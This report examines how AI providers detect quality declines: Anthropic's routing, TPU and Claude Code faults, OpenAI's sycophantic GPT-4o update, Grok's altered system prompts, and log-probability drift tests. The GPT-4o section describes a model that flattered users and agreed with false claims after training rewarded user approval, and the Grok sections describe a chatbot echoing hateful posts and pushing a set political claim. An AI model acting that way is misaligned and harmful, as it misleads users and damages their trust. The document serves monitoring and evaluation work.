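Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. It sells access directly and through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives Anthropic's explanation of the first decline.

The first fault was a routing error. On 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers meant for a forthcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, the way Anthropic spreads requests across servers, misrouted many more. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Routing was "sticky", so a user's follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting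 peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on 18 September. The postmortem does not explain why the wrong servers gave worse answers, or how much worse they were.

The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic put a wrong setting on its Google TPU chips. The models then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply, and some got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

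The third fault, also on TPUs, affected how Claude chose each token. A model gives every next token a probability, and the software picks one at random from the most likely tokens. To find those tokens quickly, Anthropic used an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. But a bug in Google's compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method drop the most likely token.

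Suppose the kitchenware shop's assistant has written "Faulty goods are covered for" and gives "60" a 90% probability of coming next, "30" 8% and everything else 2%. If the software drops "60" and picks from the rest in proportion to their probabilities, it will write "30" four times out of five, and the customer will get a fluent sentence with the wrong number.

A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the compiler bug. Anthropic added it after noticing that its software sometimes dropped the most likely token when the randomness setting was zero. Its engineers later blamed a mismatch in precision, because some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers and could rank different tokens first. On 26 August 2025 they deployed a fix for the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler bug. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and believes it also affected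 Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests. It reversed the change on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and on 12 September for Opus 3. It later switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens, which is slightly less efficient.

### Why Anthropic's checks missed them

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and its engineers tried the models by hand. It also released changes first to small "canary" groups of users. The evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent may make a syntax error, see the program fail and correct the line. If the benchmark checks only whether the final program works, the score stays the same, even though a user would have waited longer and paid for more tokens.

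The compiler fault was also hard to reproduce. It depended on how many requests the chip processed together, which operations ran before and after, and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could fail once and then work, so an engineer who tried a user's prompt and got a good answer could easily have concluded that nothing was wrong.

Anthropic's privacy controls limited when engineers could look at users' conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. This protected users but kept engineers from examples they needed. As a compromise, a program could count warning signs, such as Thai characters in replies to English prompts, and show staff only the totals. This would have helped detect the corrupted text, but not wrong answers in good English.

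Engineers also had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but nobody linked the two at first because the change seemed routine. The three faults caused different symptoms on different models and platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

*Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic's first public notice, which concerned only Opus and reported 56.5 hours of lower quality after a software rollout, with malformed responses and trouble calling tools. The dates match those of the corrupted text. On 9 September, Anthropic's status report *Model output quality* (2025) described two more faults, in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. In it, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped isolate these faults.

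Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, continuous evaluation of its live systems, and better tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. His criticism seems fair for the compiler fault, because a test that compared the approximate list of likely tokens with an exact one under realistic conditions could have found the missing token without anyone grading an answer.

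### How a small fault disappears in an average

The routing error would have been difficult to find by grading answers, even with good graders. Suppose that 10% of ordinary Sonnet 4 answers fail and 30% of misrouted ones do. Both rates are assumptions, since Anthropic published neither. When 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall failure rate is

0.992 × 10% + 0.008 × 30% = 10.16%

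An operator comparing answers from before and after the fault has to distinguish 10.16% from 10%. For failure rates p₁ and p₂, a standard formula for the number of graded answers needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of comparisons in which nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

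| Comparison | Assumed failure rates | Graded answers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, before and after 0.8% is misrouted | 10% and 10.16% | about 555,000 |
| All traffic, before and after 16% is misrouted | 10% and 13.2% | about 1,600 |
| Correct servers and wrong servers | 10% and 30% | about 60 |

The last row requires each answer to be labelled with the group of servers, or server pool, that produced it. The operator can then compare pools directly, so answers from other pools no longer dilute the fault. Without the label, even a continuous test on the live system would have been weak during most of August, because only about one test prompt in 125 would have reached the wrong servers.

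Operators rarely know in advance which label matters, so they might have to compare dozens of groups by server, chip, software version and region. With 50 comparisons at the 5% level, they should expect two or three false alarms. Limiting false alarms to 0.1% per comparison raises the number of answers needed in each group only from about 60 to about 130. Checking 50 groups would then take about 6,500 graded answers, far fewer than the 1.1 million needed to detect the fault from the overall average.

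Comparing server pools on live traffic can mislead, because servers meant for long documents tend to receive harder requests. Sending the same prompts to every pool is safer. Comparing software releases can mislead in a similar way if keen users install the new version first. An operator can avoid this by choosing at random who gets the new version and comparing both versions over the same days.

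Counting the short requests that reached the long-document servers might have been enough to detect this fault. If none should ever go there, 8,000 in a million would stand out, and nobody would have to read the replies. But someone would have needed to write a rule against such routing beforehand, and Anthropic's engineers may have thought the routing was harmless.

### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

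Claude Code reads and edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It uses the models through Anthropic's programming interface, or API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces the second decline to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The API was unaffected, so outside tests that send prompts directly to it would have missed all three changes.

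On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers, and at high effort Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, Claude was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks at medium effort. The company explained the change in a message inside the program. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, so Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people left it at medium. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April and now says that lowering the default was the wrong trade-off.

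Anthropic made the second change, on 26 March, to save time and money. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation as a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic also keeps a cache of the work the model has already done on the conversation, so that the model need not process the whole history again for each request. The cache expires after a period without activity. Anthropic therefore decided that if a session had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code would delete the old reasoning once, before resuming, to leave less text to process again.

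A bug made Claude Code delete Claude's earlier reasoning on every later turn as well. Claude kept working but gradually lost its record of the reasons for its actions, so it repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. The deletions also changed the conversation's history, so the stored work no longer matched it and the model had to process the text again. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

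On 16 April, when it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task required more. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality from the instruction. During its investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

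The instruction went to everyone who used the affected models in Claude Code, so its effect was not diluted, but it was small. If, for example, the evaluation score fell from 80% to 77% (Anthropic gives neither score), it would take about 2,900 graded answers for each version to detect the drop reliably, by the same formula. A test of 500 tasks would detect it only about one time in five, although giving both versions the same tasks would improve the odds.

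Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but could not at first reproduce the problems in its evaluations or its staff's own use of the product. It says two unrelated experiments made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company and concerned how messages queued on the server. The other changed how Claude Code displayed its reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The bug also appeared only after an hour's pause, which a short automated test would not include. The faulty code passed several human and automated code reviews, as well as unit tests and end-to-end tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic later had its models review the code again. Given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

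Anthropic plans to have more of its staff use the exact version that customers have. It will also run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions, and use more gradual releases for any change that might reduce intelligence. Gradual releases also let it compare users with and without a change, which was impossible for the length limit if everyone received it on the same day.

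### What ordinary telemetry might have revealed

Anthropic's accounts describe the faults and give their dates, but mostly do not describe its telemetry. The last two columns of this table are therefore inferred from how each fault worked, except for the extra cache misses, which Anthropic reports.

| Fault | From first appearance to main fix | Signal likely to have changed | Likely interpretation |
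|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | short requests on long-document servers | noise at first, then a side effect of load balancing |
| Corrupted text | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | unexpected scripts; failed tool calls | a fault |
| Dropped tokens | 26 August to 12 September 2025 | possibly more retries | noise |
| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | fewer output tokens; shorter delays | an intended saving |
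| Deleted reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | more cache misses | a fault in cost, or an expected effect of the change |
| Length limit | 16 to 20 April 2026 | fewer output tokens | an intended saving |

Only the corrupted text would have looked clearly wrong, and only if a program was checking the characters in replies. An anomaly detector could easily have detected the drop in output tokens after 4 March, but the engineers had just released a change designed to cause that drop, so they would have taken an alert as a sign that the change was working. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, defended medium effort as the best balance for most users because it saved tokens and time. The engineers could not have learned from the token count that some of the missing reasoning had been useful.

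The length limit may not have reduced the total, because Anthropic introduced it together with a wordier model and the two effects could have cancelled out. A comparison for Opus 4.6 alone would have avoided this problem, since that model received the same instruction without becoming wordier.

Cache misses were the most promising of the 2026 signals, and Anthropic was already monitoring them. A month before the bug, Willison (2026) quoted a member of the Claude Code team who said that the team had alerts on the cache hit rate, the share of input that comes from the cache, and declared an incident if it fell too low. Anthropic has not said whether the bug triggered one of these alerts. The affected sessions might have been too small a share of traffic to do so. If they made up a tenth of requests and their hit rate fell from 90% to 30%, the overall rate would fall only from 90% to 84%, which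 would not trigger an alert set at 80%.

An engineer who compared sessions before and after an hour's pause would have found a much larger difference. Some of it was intended, since the first request after a long pause always misses the cache. But the second and third requests should hit it, so repeated misses there would have indicated a bug. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* describes a tool that customers can now use for this kind of search. It compares consecutive requests and identifies where they start to differ, which for this bug would presumably have been where the reasoning was missing.

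### User complaints as a detector

A fault that affected the same people repeatedly was easier for users to notice than to detect from averages. Suppose each person receives 20 answers and complains if at least six fail. With no fault and the assumed 10% failure rate, about 1.1% of people would complain by chance. Among people whose every message went to the wrong servers, where the assumed failure rate is 30%, 58% would complain.

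| Share of people on the wrong servers | Average failure rate | Complaints | Complaints from people on the wrong servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | about 1,100 | none |
| 0.8% | 10.16% | about 1,600 | about 30% |
| 16% | 13.2% | about 10,300 | about 91% |

At 0.8%, the average failure rate barely changes, but complaints rise by about 40% because sticky routing concentrates the failures on fewer users. If the misrouted messages were spread evenly over everyone, complaints would rise by only about 8%. Real users are less consistent than the table assumes, and most never complain, so the table illustrates only the mechanism.

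The middle row may also explain why Anthropic was slow to act. In both declines, it struggled to distinguish early complaints from normal variation in feedback. With 0.8% of people affected, about 70% of the complaints in this example come from people whose servers work properly, and an engineer who investigated those would find nothing. Total complaints can also rise because the service has more customers or other people are complaining online. Willison observed in August 2025 that complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded.

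Dismissing such complaints also does harm. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users cancelled their subscriptions, and many suspected that Anthropic was secretly saving computing power. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it attributed the decline to specific technical causes and has said that it never deliberately degrades its models. Outsiders could not have settled this from token counts, which would fall the same way whether the aim was to save computing power or to make the product faster.

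Logs from a single user can be more informative than a general complaint. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching code before changing it to editing first. Such a shift can be detected from tool names alone, without judging the quality of the edits. This evidence is only suggestive, because a change in the work she was giving Claude could have a similar effect. Laurenzo also found that Claude was reasoning less. Cherny replied that a recent update had stopped saving the reasoning in users' local files, which had probably influenced that part of the analysis.

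Operators can use telemetry to test a complaint even when the telemetry would not have raised an alarm. In another post, Cherny described reading five transcripts a user had submitted. Telemetry showed that every request had used high effort, which ruled out the new default as the cause. Claude had produced no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as part of a software version, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected a feature that lets the model decide how long to reason on each turn. Five transcripts are too few to establish this, and Anthropic's later account does not include it among the three causes, but engineers knew where to look because of the user's report.

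Complaints depend on somebody reading the output. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who said that programmers notice a decline when they work with Claude directly, but that in an automated process the damage may not appear until several tasks later. The user was worried about Claude Code passing work to Haiku, a cheaper model. Users could see this only in detailed logs. A trace that records which model answered each call would make it easy to check.

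### Similar cases at other companies

OpenAI had a less clear-cut case in autumn 2025, when complaints about Codex, its programming agent, increased. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the investigation. Neither OpenAI's own use of Codex nor its main product metrics had revealed a problem. The team moved all staff to the same set-up as customers and changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a report to the exact hardware that had produced the answer. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

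The team also ran evaluations on each type of hardware and built statistical models that used details such as software version, server group and hardware to predict whether users would return. In both analyses, some older hardware appeared to perform slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. Engineers found another bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer, much like Claude's corrupted text. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

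OpenAI did not find one large fault that explained the complaints about Codex. Part of the cause may have been a change in how people used it. When a conversation nearly fills the space the model can read, Codex replaces it with a summary. A growing share of sessions included such summaries, and evaluations confirmed that performance got worse as the number of summaries in a session rose. Users were also connecting Codex to more tools. Some complaints that tasks were taking longer were accurate, even though OpenAI's measurements showed that delays had fallen over time. In a few of the reported sessions, the model was retrying tasks and allowing more time for each attempt, which could make the whole job slower even if each response was fast.

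OpenAI's investigation may have missed a fault. According to *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the outside user johnzfitch, a security change released on 1 October 2025 introduced the fault, which was still there when OpenAI published its findings on 31 October. The user reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with benchmarks and a way to reproduce the fault, and says it was fixed the next day.

In July 2026, a fault in the LiteLLM gateway lowered cache hit rates, as the deleted reasoning had, but did not make Claude's answers worse. Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) report that two versions of the gateway broke caching for Claude Code sessions that ran through Amazon Bedrock. Among customers who reported the problem, cache hit rates fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending doubled or tripled. Every request still returned status 200 and a correct answer. A fall in the hit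 rate can therefore show that something has broken, but an operator has to examine the answers to learn whether their quality has fallen too.

Public notices can be just as ambiguous. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI opened a status report called *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026). In the first entry, it listed three affected parts of the API and said only that it was investigating a potential issue. "Degraded performance" could mean slow responses or failed requests as easily as poor answers.

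## GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's altered instructions, 2025

Complaints rose when faults made Claude's answers worse, but users in trials had preferred the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025. This version, then ChatGPT's default model, was sycophantic. It flattered people and agreed with them when it should not have. The same year, xAI's chatbot Grok misbehaved on the social network X after changes to its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each user's message. Comparing the prompt's text with an earlier version could have detected those changes, but a similar check would not have helped OpenAI, which had changed its model on purpose.

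### How the update passed OpenAI's checks

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, blamed the model's flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published three days later, gives a fuller account. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with other changes, including to memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

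Suppose a customer tells the kitchenware shop's assistant that he will mend his kettle's frayed cord with tape. During training, a reply that warns him scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while one that praises his idea scores 0.7 and 0.8. If user ratings count for 25% of the total, the warning scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.725. If they count for 40%, the praise scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.72. Giving user ratings more weight can therefore make the model more flattering, even though nobody wanted that.

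Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared prompts, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small group and compares them with the rest. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

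OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, people who had talked to the model noticed something wrong before the launch, but OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers.

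The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

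### What a log detector would have seen

OpenAI's accounts of the incident give no figures for latency, errors or token counts, but all three could look normal while a model flatters users, as they could with the wrong answer about the kettle.

Usage probably did change. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the A/B test were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. A detector that flagged rises as well as falls might have raised an alert, but staff would probably have welcomed the rise because the ChatGPT team already treated the return rate as an important measure of success.

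Stored conversations would have contained the evidence, but OpenAI's investigators were searching for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and not yet for psychological distress. One of the first signs came in March, a month before the update, when people emailed OpenAI's leaders about conversations in which ChatGPT seemed to understand them as no person ever had.

Those emails also suggest that the baseline was already bad. OpenAI restored a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A detector trained on early April behaviour would have classified the rollback as a full recovery.

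### Why user approval pointed the wrong way

User approval does not measure quality when users enjoy a fault, such as flattery. Approval usually falls when a fault produces something users dislike, such as gibberish or a lost refund, and an operator who has seen this many times may reasonably start to treat approval as a measure of quality.

For example, suppose that customers make a false claim in 5% of the shop's conversations. They give a thumbs-up 80% of the time if the assistant agrees and 50% of the time if it corrects them. Approval in all other conversations is 70%. An update then makes the assistant agree with false claims three times as often:

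| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| False claims the assistant agrees with | 20% | 60% |
| Approval in conversations with a false claim | 56% | 68% |
| Approval in all conversations | 69.3% | 69.9% |

An alert for falling approval would not go off, because approval rises. By the formula used above for Claude's graded answers, the shop would need about 92,000 ratings of each version to detect the 0.6-percentage-point rise reliably, and it would then count the result in the update's favour.

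Training on approval makes the problem worse, because it favours anything that raises approval, including flattery. OpenAI's A/B test was a poor check on a model that had learned from ratings, because the test also relied on ratings, preferences and usage, and so could reward the same flattery.

Ratings of single replies also miss effects that build up over many replies. Someone may enjoy the first compliment but grow distrustful by the tenth, which could be one reason people liked the update in the trial but complained about it within days of the launch.

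An improvement later did poorly on the same kind of measure. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

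### Measuring agreement directly

A direct test needs claims that the tester already knows to be false. The tester asks about each claim neutrally, then again with the user insisting on the wrong answer. If the assistant answers the neutral question correctly but gives way to the insistent user, ignorance cannot explain the mistake. The grader needs the correct answer and should ignore whether the reply would please the user. At the rates in the table, about 20 false claims put to each model version would detect the change, because conversations without false claims would no longer dilute it.

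Opinions and emotions are harder to test. A reply about the soggy cereal café can't be checked against a correct answer, and OpenAI says that the updated model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Someone would have to describe what a good reply looks like in these cases. The tests should also include long conversations and the memory feature, which OpenAI found could sometimes make sycophancy worse. Some of this testing was clearly possible by 2025, since Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

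### Three changes to Grok's instructions

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports three incidents in 2025 in which Grok users on X received a version with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed employees for two and a bad update for the third.

In February, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could find it because xAI left the prompt open for anyone to read. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and that xAI reversed it as soon as people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

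The second change came on 14 May at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement that an unauthorised modification directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects, and users shared screenshots. xAI said the change had circumvented its review process, but did not say who had made it.

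The third incident began on 7 July at about 11 p.m. Pacific time. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to "an upstream code path" had restored old instructions. The next day, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's staff noticed bad responses that morning, but the update was live for 16 hours before they disabled the chatbot.

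xAI's engineers looked for the cause by removing parts of the instructions, as Anthropic later did with Claude Code's. They blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "politically correct" people, another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and another to reply like a human and be engaging. Together, these made Grok echo hateful posts in the same thread.

### Change records as a detector

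System prompts suit older detection methods much better than conversations do. A service uses only a few of them at a time, its staff wrote them all, and a new one should appear only when someone has decided to change it. An operator can therefore check them with an exact rule:

1. Store the approved prompts where nobody can change one without a second person's approval.
2. Each time the service assembles a prompt, replace the parts that vary, such as the date, with placeholders, much as a log parser does.
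3. Compute a hash of the result, which is a short code that almost certainly changes if any character does, and record it in the trace.
4. Raise an alert if the hash is not on the approved list.

This rule needs no training data and no access to users' messages. On 14 May it could have raised an alert at Grok's first reply under the new prompt, if the person who changed the prompt could not also change the list.

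Where the operator applies the rule matters, because a review of the prompt files alone could have missed the July fault, which came from code that affected which instructions Grok received. xAI had promised in May to publish its prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, but the published prompts did not expose the fault either. Willison found in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness was missing from the published history. xAI was updating that history by hand, and he recommended publishing each new prompt automatically.

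Some changes in behaviour do not show up in an operator's own records. Willison (2025) also quotes a 15 July statement in which xAI said that the newer Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. Its answer depended on what other people had published and could therefore change even if xAI changed nothing.

### Detecting a change and judging it

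A hash can show that the instructions have changed, but not whether the new ones are worse. Statistical tests of a model's outputs have the same limitation. For each incident, the following table separates detecting a change from judging whether it made things worse. The last two columns are inferences from the companies' explanations.

| Incident | What changed | Could a change record reveal it? | Could a reviewer judge it without seeing replies? |
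|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April | training signals and data | yes, but as a planned release | probably not |
| Grok, February | an instruction about sources | yes | yes |
| Grok, May | an instruction to give a set political response | yes | yes |
| Grok, July | code that restored old instructions | yes, if it covers the assembled prompt | only partly |

A reviewer would probably have questioned the July line about offending people, but could easily have approved an instruction to be engaging. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). If he is right, reading a prompt doesn't reliably predict its effects, so operators should also test the replies.

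Testing replies also helps only if the results can stop a release, which the doubts of OpenAI's expert testers did not.

### What the companies monitored afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. It also reports that, in a random sample of replies to real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The sample is more useful evidence for monitoring because it covers what people actually ask. But OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader produced the test results, they could overstate the improvement, because the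 model may have learned to score well with that grader.

OpenAI also began searching conversations for signs of harm. After GPT-5's release, its staff analysed a sample and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people.

By 2026, OpenAI was testing new models on past conversations. OpenAI says its staff take recent conversations, remove the old model's reply and have the new model write another. They count the problems in the new replies, then count them again in live traffic after release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports a trial with four models and about 1.3 million conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for GPT-5.4, when the rate of a problem changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether the problem would become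 more or less common 92% of the time.

This gives OpenAI a far wider range of inputs than a list of test prompts, and a way of judging replies that doesn't depend on whether users liked them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies this method to disallowed content. It forecasts, for example, that disallowed replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%, and says that monitoring of such categories continues after launch. The new model rewrites only the last reply in each conversation, and the earlier replies all come from the old model, so the method could underestimate flattery that builds up over many exchanges.

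There is also some evidence that OpenAI still tracks sycophancy itself. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* (Thurrott) reports, without giving a figure, that a research lead listed sycophancy among the areas improved in an update to GPT-5.5 Instant later that year.

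xAI's record is weaker. In May 2025 it promised extra checks on prompt changes and a team working around the clock to deal with bad answers that its automated systems had missed. The July failure came less than eight weeks later. In March 2026, X was investigating Grok again, this time over racist and hateful posts written in response to users' prompts, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). If users' prompts alone were enough to produce those posts, even a complete record of xAI's changes would not have caught them. A person or a program would have had to read each reply before Grok posted it.

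## Hourly tests of 189 model endpoints

A provider's customers can't see its change records or other people's conversations, but they can run a fixed-prompt test, sending its model the same prompt every hour and comparing the answers. Keeping the prompt fixed rules out input shift, so any difference beyond chance is behavioural drift. A reliable comparison usually takes many answers, which cost money, so Chauvin and colleagues asked for only one token at a time, making the test cheap enough to run on 189 endpoints.

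### One token in, one token out

Some providers return log probabilities along with the answer. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens, usually 5 to 20 of them. A probability of 60% has a natural logarithm of about −0.51, and 30% has one of about −1.20. Log probabilities show how likely the alternatives to the chosen token were, which an ordinary answer does not.

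Chauvin and colleagues send the prompt "x" and request one token of output. Longer prompts worked only slightly better. The longest they tried, 33 tokens, raised the AUROC by about 0.01.

Even an unchanged model returns slightly different log probabilities each time. Servers process several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the chip rounds its calculations. Successive requests may also go to different chips. The tester therefore has to compare averages:

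S = (1/n) Σ |ā₁ − ā₂|

Here ā₁ and ā₂ are a token's average log probability in the first and second periods, and n is the number of different tokens in the responses. If a token is missing from one response, the method uses the lowest log probability in that response, because the missing token's log probability cannot be higher.

In this invented example, a tester sends "x" three times on Monday and three times on Tuesday, and the model returns log probabilities for two tokens:

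| | "X" | "It" |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's responses | −0.50, −0.52, −0.51 | −1.22, −1.19, −1.19 |
| Monday's average | −0.51 | −1.20 |
| Tuesday's responses | −0.70, −0.68, −0.69 | −0.91, −0.93, −0.92 |
| Tuesday's average | −0.69 | −0.92 |
| Difference | 0.18 | 0.28 |

S is the average of the two differences, 0.23. To check whether noise could explain it, the tester uses a permutation test, which pools the six responses and repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of three, recalculating S each time. If nothing changed overnight, the S from the real split should be typical of these values. The p-value is the share of splits in which S is at least 0.23.

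There are 20 ways to split six responses. Only the real split and its mirror image give 0.23, while the others give about 0.08, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, which is weak evidence. With ten responses a day there are 184,756 possible splits, and if again only the real split and its mirror image gave the highest value, the p-value would be about 0.00001.

In this example, the probability of "X" fell from about 60% to 50%. By the formula used above for Claude's graded answers, a tester who saw only the chosen token would need about 380 answers from each day to detect this drop reliably.

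### A benchmark of 290 altered models

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on five open-weight models, whose developers have published the numerical weights that determine the models' behaviour. They made 58 altered versions of each by training it a little further, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. They then measured how well three methods could tell the altered versions from the originals:

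| Method | Prompts | AUROC (95% interval) | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | the letter "x" | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Small question set | 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Comparing sampled text | 25 prompts with 50-token answers | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs assume each prompt is sent once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. The first two intervals overlap, so log-probability tracking may not be better overall than asking algebra questions, but it costs over 2,000 times less.

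It was also more sensitive to some small changes. It could reliably detect the deletion of one weight in 1,024, whereas the question set could do so only when about one in 16 was deleted, and the text comparison only when half were. It could often detect a single step of further training on one conversation. All three methods struggled with LoRA, a less resource-intensive kind of training that adjusts a model through a small add-on. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as an ordinary step did.

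The largest of these models had only 8 billion parameters, and Chauvin and colleagues ran them on their own machines. Commercial services, which may spread requests over several kinds of hardware, are probably noisier.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

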